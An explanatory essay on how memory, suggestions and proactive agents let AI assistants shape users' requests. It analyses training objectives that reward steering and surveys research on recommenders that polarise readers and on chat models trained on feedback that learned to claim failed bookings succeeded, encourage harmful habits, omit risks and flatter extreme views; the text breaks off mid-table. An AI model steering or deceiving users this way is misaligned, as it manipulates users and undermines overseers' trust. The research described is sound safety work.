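# How memory, suggestions and proactive proposals let AI assistants shape what users ask for

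## How can an assistant influence what its user asks for next?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks on a user's instructions. Early versions of ChatGPT, the best-known example, began every conversation with no record of earlier ones and did nothing until the user typed. Developers have since added three features that give assistants some influence over what users ask for next. Persistent memory stores information about a user after one conversation and supplies it to the model in later ones. Suggested next steps are follow-up questions, offers or prompts that the user can accept with a click or a short reply. Proactive proposals are tasks that the assistant puts forward without a request. This influence is often intended, since people cannot ask for help they do not know exists. It becomes a concern for AI safety where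 developers also train the assistant on how users respond, because training may then favour an assistant that changes its users' requests over one that only carries them out.

Suppose a user named Owen asks an assistant on Monday to fix a formula in his household budget, and mentions in passing that his landlord is raising the rent in March. The assistant fixes the formula and stores a note about the rent. On Tuesday Owen opens the app to ask about something else and sees a button above the text box labelled "Find cheaper flats near my office." He had half meant to write to the landlord to ask for a smaller increase. Instead he taps the button, and its text enters the conversation as his own message. The assistant returns a dozen flats and offers to arrange viewings.

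Nothing improper has happened, and Owen may well end up better off in a cheaper flat. But the assistant itself wrote the instruction it carried out on Tuesday, based on a remark that wasn't a request. Anyone checking whether the assistant did what Owen asked would conclude that it did, and would have concluded the same if the button had offered to draft a letter to the landlord instead.

Owen is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. An *instruction* is the text that specifies what the assistant should do now, whoever wrote it. The *policy* is the rule that determines the assistant's next output from everything it is given, including the instruction and stored notes. In a language model, this rule is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Reward* is the score that guides the adjustment, making high-scoring outputs more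 likely in similar circumstances.

Developers can derive reward from a user's behaviour in several ways. An engagement signal records use, such as clicks, replies, session length and return visits the next day. An acceptance signal records whether the user accepted a suggestion, and a completion signal records whether the assistant finished its task. Owen's Tuesday would score well on all three. The letter to the landlord would probably have scored lower on engagement, because it takes one short session, and lower on completion too if the developer counted the landlord's reply.

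### From a remark to a stored note

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes two ways ChatGPT has formed memories. The first, "saved memories", dates from April 2024. The model wrote these notes during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It saved nothing without such a cue, and its notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reviews the chat history and curates memories without the user asking. The 2026 version makes this process the foundation of the memory system. It draws on many conversations and updates memories over time, so a note about an upcoming trip is later changed to say that the trip has happened.

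Owen's remark about the rent probably would not have triggered the 2024 feature, because he did not ask the assistant to remember anything. A background process can pick up such remarks, which gives the assistant much more material for suggestions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources.

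A stored note has no effect until the software adds it to the model's *context*, the text supplied along with each new message. When Owen writes on Tuesday, the system selects notes that seem relevant and places them in the context beside his message, and the model uses all of this text to write its reply. The model's weights don't change. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history when this is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. It may also use remembered details to phrase a web search, so memory can affect which pages the model reads as well as what it writes.

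In one of the company's own demonstrations, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, the model suggests Marina Bay, the older neighbourhoods and either the botanic gardens or the resort island of Sentosa, with meals at open-air food centres. With memory, it can draw on stored details about the user, who likes photographing wildlife, needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating. It then suggests a day at the wildlife parks, puts the food centres last in a ranking of five, and advises skipping Sentosa unless the user specifically wants a beach. This answer is plainly better for that user, but it also makes some later requests more likely than others. A traveller who has just read that Sentosa is not for them will probably not ask about its beaches next.

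OpenAI evaluates memory on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. It compares the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on all three, and reports that the newest is better at recalling relevant facts and applying preferences, and substantially better on prompts where the right answer changes over time. In the recall test, the model scores when its reply correctly uses information it has about the user. These are sensible measures of whether memory works, but they all start from a prompt the tester has already written, so they can't show whether memory changes what users ask for next.

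Users can review the main points of what ChatGPT has stored about them on a summary page, where they can also correct details or specify which topics it should bring up and when. OpenAI warns, however, that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Owen could perhaps find the line about his rent, but he could not be sure of finding everything that led to the button. Besides prompting suggestions, stored notes may carry errors forward or make a model more likely to agree with its user.

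### Closing offers and predicted messages

The simplest kind of suggested next step is a sentence at the end of a reply. In the Singapore demonstration, the model finishes by asking for the exact free dates and whether the hotel is fixed, and offers to then produce a day-by-day plan with restaurant targets. If the traveller answers, "14th to 16th, hotel is fixed," they adopt the model's offer as their request by supplying the missing details, without writing a request themselves.

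A more explicit version appeared on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced "composer predictions" for Codex, the company's coding agent. After Codex responds, the message box may show a prediction of what the user will want to write next. Pressing Tab accepts the text without sending it, so the user can still review or edit it. The feature is in beta for adult Pro subscribers and is on by default, but users can turn it off. Predictions are free during the beta, but an accepted prediction counts against the user's allowance once sent, like any other message.

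Here the assistant's software drafts the principal's instruction. The user must still send it, which is a safeguard that Owen's button lacked, but its value depends on whether people stop to read the draft. Accepted predictions also complicate later training on these conversations, because once sent they appear in the transcript as user messages. Unless the developer records where the words came from, a training process could not distinguish a wish the user arrived at alone from one the software proposed.

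A prediction and a suggestion may look identical on screen, but they serve different purposes. A predictor tries to produce the message the user would have written anyway, so a perfect one would save typing without changing what the user asks for. A suggestion is most useful when the user would not have thought of it. In practice, showing someone a prediction can change what they write, so a system designed only to forecast requests can also influence those requests.

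### Agents that propose tasks

An assistant that makes proactive proposals doesn't wait for the user to start a conversation. On 25 September 2025 OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse to Pro users on mobile phones. Pulse does research unprompted and delivers personalised updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. Users can influence later research by indicating what was useful. Pulse therefore mainly gives users material to read, which they can follow up or ignore, and they rarely have to approve an action.

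There is a serious case for proactive assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that ordinary chat is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves the burden of the next step on the user. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, similarly argues in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chat requires people to give specific instructions and understand what AI can do. On this view, people's requests are a poor guide to what would help them, and an assistant that never influenced those requests would fail to provide much of the help it could. The technology newsletter Platformer was more wary. Its article *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* described the product as the arrival of both a more proactive AI and "a new feed to scroll", and asked readers whether this sounded familiar. The comparison is apt in at least one respect, since a feed also selects what people see before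 they ask for anything.

Muse, which Meta released in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a personal agent, meaning an assistant that can carry out a sequence of actions by itself. It runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent remembers what matters to a person so that it can make unprompted suggestions and act on details mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, propose a menu for the user's dinner party, and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything it does that reaches the internet. Users can inspect a record of what the agent has done and plans to do, decide which apps it may connect to,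 and tell it to forget specific things.

OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and then learns how its user likes to work. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the agent can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. During this "proactive research" it has read-only access to those apps, so it cannot send messages or change anything in them. If it finds something that may be useful, it tells the user, and since late October it has been able to tell some subscribers in the United States by text message. The user can then approve, amend or ignore the suggestion.

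In *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, Riley (2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI gives a similar example in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published when it extended the product to Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026. The agent finds that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. By November, proposals also covered health. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for November 2026 mention rescheduling a workout that conflicts with a meeting, and reminders about preventive care that draw on connected medical records.

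In the invoice and refund cases, the agent does much of the work before telling the user. The user can agree with a tap, but to ask for the same thing themselves, they would have had to notice the problem, decide it was worth the trouble and describe it. This has no downside when the user has simply forgotten an invoice, but when the user is undecided, it gives the finished draft an advantage over alternatives nobody has drafted, even if the agent didn't choose the best option.

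People who use these products may well find the unrequested proposals valuable. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) says she had been one of the biggest sceptics of agents. She set up a dot on a whim and, without giving it any further input, began to receive observations that amazed her. This is one journalist's impression and doesn't measure how often the proposals are good.

Users define what a dot may do on its own. Riley reports that an automatic check called auto-review must clear any action that might affect an account or disclose information before the dot takes it. OpenAI also monitors dots and can interrupt one whose work raises a safety problem. For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature OpenAI introduced in November, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The December update added a view where users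 can watch, stop or redirect background work.

All of these rules, and Meta's as well, govern actions such as sending an email or moving money out of an account. A proposal needs no such approval because it is only a message to the user, and by the time the user sees the approval screen, the agent has already chosen and framed the task. Approval protects users well against an agent that does something they don't want, but much less against one that influences what they want, because the more it has influenced them, the more readily they will approve.

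### What the makers disclose about training

Whether any of this feeds back into the model depends on how developers use the resulting data, and their public statements about that are fairly general. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, and users can turn it off. By default, the company does not train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. That statement does not specifically mention Pulse or dots, though dots draw on the same memory. Meta lets Muse users opt out of having their interactions train its models, and says Muse does not share conversations, or data on its dedicated computer, with Meta's advertising systems.

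Neither company says in these statements whether a tap on a suggestion or an approved proposal counts as a reward. "Improving models" could cover anything from correcting factual mistakes to training directly on acceptance. The promise about advertising is worth having, but it addresses a separate issue, because an assistant can have an incentive to keep users busy even without advertisers.

Riley reports that each dot learns its owner's preferences from feedback, but "learn" can mean two things here. An agent can write a note ("prefers short summaries") and read it next time, which changes the behaviour of one person's agent and involves no reward in the sense defined above. Or the developer can collect feedback from many users and adjust the weights, which changes the policy itself. Both would feel much the same to the user, but only adjusting the weights could strengthen a general tendency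 to produce certain kinds of request because it had scored well.

### Influence and steering

An assistant might do four things to Owen that look alike from the outside. It might give him information, for instance that similar flats in his street cost less than his landlord is now asking. He may then make a different request because he knows more, though his aims haven't changed. It might instead offer him an option, such as a search for flats or a draft letter. This brings a possible request to his attention without telling him anything new about the housing market. Which options appear, and in what order, can matter a great deal, as it did on Tuesday when there was only one button.

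An assistant can go further and change what its user wants. Suppose only the rent bothered Owen at first, but over the following month the assistant shows him one attractive neighbourhood after another, until he wants to move for its own sake. This isn't necessarily bad, and friends, teachers and novels change what people want all the time. But it makes it harder to judge the assistant by Owen's satisfaction, because when he gives his verdict in April, he no longer wants what he wanted on Monday evening.

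*Steering* means changing what a principal later asks for because the change serves the assistant's training reward, whether or not it also serves the principal. Unlike the other three, steering is defined by why the behaviour exists, and an assistant can steer through any of them. It could steer Owen using only true information. The model need not plan to steer or be aware of doing so. It is enough for training to have strengthened the habit of making such suggestions because higher-scoring requests tended to follow. A rough test is whether the assistant would have shown Owen the same button if its training reward had not depended on what he asked for next.

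A single transcript can rarely show whether a suggestion was steering. A model rewarded in training for extra sessions could produce the same button, with the same words, as one that had only learned from ordinary text that people with rising rents look for cheaper flats. The outcome for Owen doesn't settle the question either, because he might benefit from steering or lose by an honest mistake.

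Influence by itself is therefore neither harmful nor evidence of an incentive to steer requests. An app that picked its buttons at random from a fixed list would still affect what Owen asked for, even without any training on his behaviour. Every useful answer also affects later requests, because people take the last reply into account when they ask their next question. Pulse, Muse and dots show that assistants with very large numbers of potential users now have regular channels for affecting requests, some of which operate before the user has said anything. An assistant has an incentive to use these channels for steering only if its training objective makes its score depend on which requests come later.

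## When does a training objective reward changing the user's instructions?

A small mathematical model can show which training objectives make an assistant's score depend on its user's later requests. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Researchers often train a *goal-conditioned policy*, a decision rule that receives its goal as an input, so that the same robot arm can open a drawer or pick up a bowl depending on the command. An assistant also receives its goal as an input, in the form of the user's instruction, but its replies can affect which instruction comes next.

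### The assistant as a goal-conditioned policy

Each request Owen makes to the assistant is one step. At step t the assistant receives an instruction gₜ and a state sₜ, which is everything else in its context, such as stored notes and uploaded files. It produces an output aₜ, which is the whole reply, including any closing offer or button. A reward function r(sₜ, aₜ, gₜ) scores the reply against the instruction, so the same letter to the landlord might score 1 if Owen had asked for a letter and 0 if he had asked for flats.

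In standard goal-conditioned training, the goal stays fixed for a whole episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, write this assumption out for robots that follow written commands. In their model, the probability of moving from state s and goal g to state s′ and goal g′ after action a is

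ρ(s′ | s, a) · 1{g′ = g}

The second factor is 1 if the new goal equals the old goal and 0 otherwise, so no action can change the goal. This convention is well established. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) specifies that the goal "remains constant for the duration of the episode", and *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) likewise samples a goal at the start of each episode. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on written instructions as an extension of the same framework.

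A model trained only in this way learns nothing about changing its instructions. Every action it tried left the goal as it was, so reward could not favour actions that change the goal, or actions that leave it alone. To describe an assistant, we have to replace the factor 1{g′ = g} with

P(gₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, gₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next instruction, given the current one and the assistant's reply. This covers Owen's own changes of mind as well as the assistant's influence.

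Once the instruction can change, a developer has to decide which instruction to judge later outcomes by. *First-instruction scoring*, also called goal-preserving evaluation, uses the one Owen gave at the start:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, g₀)

*Current-instruction scoring*, also called goal-steering evaluation, uses whichever instruction is in force at each step:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, gₜ)

These two sums are identical when the instruction never changes, which is why standard training can ignore the difference. Under *per-request credit*, the developer also judges each reply by the current instruction, but credits it only with its own term r(sₜ, aₜ, gₜ), so later steps don't count for or against it. This excludes *cross-session credit*, which is reward from a later conversation that training attributes to what the assistant did in an earlier one.

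### A worked example

Suppose Owen first asks for help negotiating a smaller rent increase. This hard task, H, succeeds only half the time because the landlord has to agree. An easy task, E, compiling a list of cheaper flats, succeeds 90% of the time. The first conversation ends with nothing settled, and Owen will come back for one more conversation.

If the assistant ends the first conversation neutrally, Owen returns to the negotiation with probability 0.8, and otherwise changes his mind by himself and asks for flats. If it pushes the easy task by describing the flats nearby, the probability that he returns to the negotiation falls to 0.3. If it discourages any change of mind, perhaps by warning that flat-hunting would weaken his position, he is certain to return to the negotiation. Pushing and discouraging each irritate Owen slightly, which lowers his rating of the first conversation by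 0.02. All these numbers are invented. The table leaves out the rest of the first conversation's score because it is the same in every case.

| How the assistant closes | Chance that Owen asks for H next | Current-instruction score | First-instruction score | Per-request credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pushing E | 0.3 | **0.76** | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Discouraging a change of mind | 1.0 | 0.48 | **0.48** | −0.02 |

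Under current-instruction scoring, the neutral closing scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Pushing scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, or 0.76 after the 0.02 loss in rating, which is still higher. The gain comes from replacing a request the assistant often fails with one it usually completes, and the assistant is no better at either task. This scoring also gives a finished list of flats the same score as a successful negotiation, no matter how much more Owen would have valued the lower rent.

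The objective rewards pushing whenever the shift in probability, multiplied by the gap in success rates, exceeds the rating penalty. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the penalty is 0.02, so the incentive would remain even if the penalty were almost ten times as large. It would disappear if the assistant succeeded at the negotiation more than 86% of the time, because the gap would then be less than 0.04. A more capable model therefore has less incentive to make this particular swap, although its users may be asking for harder things by then.

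First-instruction scoring removes the incentive to push Owen into changing his request, but it rewards the assistant for discouraging him from reconsidering. A list of flats now earns nothing, so the score for pushing falls to 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.13. A neutral closing earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, because this rule also counts Owen's own change of mind as a loss, while discouraging him earns 0.48. The assistant is rewarded for discouraging him even if he has good reason to reconsider, such as a letter from the landlord refusing to negotiate. The calculation assumes that the assistant does whatever Owen asks in the second conversation. If it could carry on with the negotiation after he had asked for flats, a neutral closing followed by disobedience would earn 0.50, more than anything else in the column.

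Per-request credit favours the neutral closing, because neither kind of influence brings any reward and both annoy Owen. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain why having no incentive to influence people is often better than having an incentive to keep them as they are. They don't want a system to stop people from changing their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence, and a system with no incentive either way has no reason to do so.

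This result depends on Owen's irritation, however. If he enjoyed hearing about the flats and rated the pushy closing 0.02 higher, per-request credit would favour pushing as well, because it removes only the reward from later requests and an assistant can still gain by pleasing its user now. The result also depends on where the developer draws the line between requests. If training treats a whole conversation as one episode, and Owen accepts the offer of flats before the conversation ends, training credits the offer with the reward for the list it prompted.

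Theorists distinguished the two sums before assistants were widely used. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares "hedonistic" agents, which judge the future by the utility function they will have at that time, with agents that judge it by their present one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides agents that use their present reward function into those that account for later changes to it and those that plan as if it will never change. In Owen's case, an assistant of the second kind would expect him to return to the negotiation whatever it said. It would value the neutral closing at 0.50 and the others at 0.48, so it would choose the neutral one. But it would have to plan with a deliberately false prediction, whereas ordinary training on real outcomes would teach it that Owen does change his mind.

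### What creates the incentive

An objective gives an assistant an incentive to influence instructions when three conditions hold. The assistant's action must affect the next instruction, later reward must depend on that instruction, and training or selection must credit the action with that reward. Robots trained with fixed goals have no such incentive because they cannot affect their commands. An assistant that earned the same reward whatever its user requested could affect the next instruction but would gain nothing by doing so. Under per-request credit, an action is credited only with reward from the current request, so it gets no credit for the later reward it helped to produce.

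First-instruction scoring meets all three conditions, even though it always scores outcomes against the same instruction. Owen's next request still determines which task the assistant works on, and therefore how much reward it gets.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this kind of incentive. It represents a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. One node stands for the agent's decision, others for its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest for facts about the world. Roughly, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision would still matter to its utility when the decision could act only through X. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

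The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. In the assistant's case, its closing words affect Owen's next request, which affects its success in the second conversation. The definition can also be checked with numbers. Under current-instruction scoring, the best closing is pushing, with a value of 0.76. If the closing and the rating it loses stay the same, but Owen makes the request he would have made after a neutral closing, the value drops to 0.56. The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from control over his request.

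This test is more informative when it finds no path, because without a path there can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If the negotiation and the list of flats succeeded equally often, the arrows would be the same, but pushing Owen towards either one would gain nothing. The test also can't distinguish pushing him towards flats from holding him to the negotiation, because both follow the same path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure how strong an incentive is, cover only a single decision, and require someone to know the causal structure already. The hardest arrow to establish from outside a deployed assistant is probably the one from later reward back to training, which OpenAI and Meta have not disclosed.

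### Choosing between versions by retention

A developer can train only on individual requests and still create the incentive when it chooses which model to release. Suppose it trains two versions of an assistant with per-request credit, and by chance version A pushes easy tasks in 5% of its closings and version B in 15%. Suppose also that 80% of users whose next request succeeds are still using the assistant a month later, compared with 40% of those whose next request fails. With the success rates in Owen's example, version A keeps 63.6% of its users and version B keeps 64.4%.

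In a trial with 100,000 users on each version, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer would release version B. Its average rating would be 0.002 lower, which hardly anyone would notice. If the next generation of models starts from version B and the developer chooses among them in the same way, the product can drift towards pushing even though no training step rewarded it. This can happen because choosing by retention gives the closing credit for the later reward.

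Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect in simulation. In one test, each learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting gained half a point immediately and lost a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learners to value only immediate reward, and those trained in the ordinary way almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, giving up immediate reward for later reward. This happened more often with large populations and frequent replacement.

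These learners were very simple, and each run contained many rounds of replacement. A company that compares a few candidate models before a release applies much weaker selection, so elaborate strategies are unlikely to arise this way. A small, common habit, such as a pushy way of ending replies, is more likely to arise because it can vary between versions by accident and affects every conversation in which it appears.

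The choice of metric can also bring later reward into training that seems to treat each request separately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The recommender picked one video at a time without planning ahead, but session length depends on the videos that come afterwards, so the prediction already included each video's effect on later behaviour. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a developer repeatedly deploys such a system, collects new data and retrains the predictor, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full long-term reinforcement learning would find.

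They caution that accurate predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder what they show. The same argument still applies to an assistant whose developer labels every reply by whether the user was still subscribed a month later. The label for a single reply then depends on all the requests the user made during that month.

### Instructions that the assistant can rig

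*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue, and the parent's answer determines which career is right. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

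They call such a process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Owen's next instruction is riggable because the probability that he asks for the negotiation varies between 0.3 and 1.0 depending on the assistant's closing. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the reward function and the agent can only discover them. For example, if both parents always agree, asking either one just reveals the answer. Owen's answer to whether his lease allows him to leave early is similar, since it depends on the lease and not on where the assistant steers the conversation.

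Some processes allow manipulation even though they cannot be rigged on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that tosses a coin to decide which colour it plays and is supposed to be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the average doesn't change, but the program will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An assistant could similarly move some users from hard tasks to easy ones and others from easy tasks to hard ones, and a developer who monitored only the overall mix of requests would see nothing unusual.

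Riggable processes can also make an agent act against every aim it might have. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child still asks her, and scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would score higher under either reward function alone. Similarly, in Owen's example, pushing lowers the rating by 0.02 whichever task he requests next, but current-instruction scoring still rewards it.

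An agent may avoid finding out what it should do. Armstrong and colleagues trained one in a grid where both parents would have said doctor. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated a reward of 4.9 for this, because not asking left the two careers equally likely to be right, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1. An assistant with this incentive might skip a clarifying question if the likely answer would commit it to the harder task.

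Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Assistants are built to accept new instructions at any time, so a developer can't stop them from influencing those instructions without making them much less useful. But the developer can control whether training rewards the rigging.

Simply rewarding an assistant for accepting changed instructions would create a different problem, because it could teach the assistant to provoke changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this problem with shutdown requests in another grid. An agent on its way to a target must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent's best strategy is to walk straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal,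 the agent makes a detour to press the button first. If the designer rewards shutting down when asked, the agent goes back to trigger the request. Hudson proposes a modified reward that avoids all three behaviours, one of several training methods meant to remove such incentives.

### When the user's standards change too

So far, Owen's instruction could change while his view of a good outcome stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cases where the person's judgement changes too. They write θₜ for the person's cognitive state at step t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function. "Real-time reward" scores each step by the person's state at that step, which resembles current-instruction scoring. "Initial reward" scores every step by the starting state θ₀, which resembles first-instruction scoring.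 "Myopic reward" counts only the immediate step, which resembles per-request credit.

Changing what Owen asks for is different from changing what he wants, and often much easier, but the same problems appear in both cases.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who would object to them now but would approve once he believed them. Under real-time reward, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so influencing Bob is the best policy if the system plans three or more steps ahead. Under initial reward, the system leaves him alone only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories, it keeps him believing, and would draw him back in if he began to doubt. Initial reward can also move someone away from their starting preferences. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he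 had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one despite that dislike.

Real-time reward can also favour an influence that the person would reject both before and after it. In another of their examples, a person's original self gives 5 to a system that does nothing and 0 to one that exerts influence. The influenced self gives 25 and 20, so it also prefers no influence but rates both options higher. Over two steps, doing nothing twice scores 10, while influencing the person first and then doing nothing scores 25. An assistant trained on ratings over many sessions could similarly earn more reward by making its users easier to please.

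Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern is general for a simple class of cases in which the influence is irreversible. If the average reward after the influence exceeds the best average available without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward exerts the influence. A short horizon can remove such incentives but may expose others. For example, clickbait raises engagement today but damages trust later, so optimizing only one step ahead favors it, while optimizing over a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

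The paper compares eight objectives and finds problems with all of them. The most cautious allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in several examples this leaves doing nothing as the only option. The examples are small, constructed cases with known reward functions, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They do suggest that a developer can't solve the problem just by choosing the right moment to consult the user, because someone still has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

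### From an incentive to a habit

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that an incentive in the objective need not become a goal in the trained network. Training adjusts weights according to the outputs the network actually produced, and it may never find the highest-scoring strategy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive affects a personal AI agent's behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. For this reason, it calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive.

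The objection is right that the theory doesn't predict what any given model will do. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. The calculations for Owen show only that an incentive is present. If an assistant never tried a pushy closing during training, reward couldn't reinforce it. Even if it did, a separate penalty for pressuring users might outweigh the gain.

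But steering, as defined earlier, requires only a habit that training has strengthened, not a goal or a plan. In the example, about a hundred conversations of each kind would usually be enough to detect that pushy closings score higher (0.76 versus 0.58). In real training, many other features of each reply also affect the score, which makes the difference harder to detect, but large developers have far more conversations to learn from.

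Training for immediate reward also doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. In a further test by Krueger and colleagues, a standard algorithm set to value only immediate reward, with no selection between learners, kept cooperating with its future self in three of five runs. Because the algorithm tended to repeat its previous action, it often cooperated just as it received the reward for cooperating one step earlier, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current action.

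The learner's strength matters too. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its users' interests. Selection between learners increased that change among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy and reduced it among weaker ones. Finding no steering in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger model trained on the same objective won't learn to steer users.

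## Do models trained on user approval learn to steer users?

Researchers have tested whether simulated recommender systems learn to steer users since 2020, and whether chat assistants do since 2024. In most of these experiments, the system learned to influence its users when doing so increased its reward. But the researchers usually recorded the user's approval or the wording of the assistant's reply, and they did not report how the user's next instruction changed in any of the experiments described here.

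### Recommenders that changed their audience

Krueger and colleagues coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the inputs it later receives. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by ending up with readers whose clicks are easier to predict. In the news simulation mentioned earlier, seeing a topic at the top of the page always made readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Selection between learners increased the change in readers' interests among the more accurate recommenders. It also made the mix of readers change faster. The simulation measured only simulated interest and the mix of readers who stayed.

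They also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in their simple cooperation test but not in the news simulation.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) found that a simulated recommender's strategy had distinct phases. The recommender offered each reader 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and its reward depended on clicks. A strongly left-wing reader initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Loosely following research on social media, the simulation made partisan readers more partisan whenever they saw an article from the other side.

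The trained recommender took roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the reader was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, even though each one initially reduced its clicks by about 0.3 on average. In the second half it returned to articles from the reader's own side and got more clicks than it could have at the start. Centrist readers did not polarise in this way, and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

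Kasirzadeh and Evans count this as exploiting "user tampering" because the recommender would have learned to make different choices if its recommendations had no effect on readers' preferences. The test for Owen's button uses the same comparison. They measured the recommender's choices and the simulated readers' clicks. A much simpler rule, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the most successful one, earned about as many clicks as the recommender. The recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it, even without a large advantage in clicks.

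### Training a chat assistant on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended this question to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They built four settings, each with a simulated user whose feedback could reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned | Outcome measured |
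|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit and a wish to continue it | To encourage the habit | The assistant's reply |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket, table or room, which the booking tool fails to book | To claim success, ignore the failure or question the plan | The assistant's reply |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks | Whether the simulated user went ahead |
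| Political questions | A question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | The assistant's reply |

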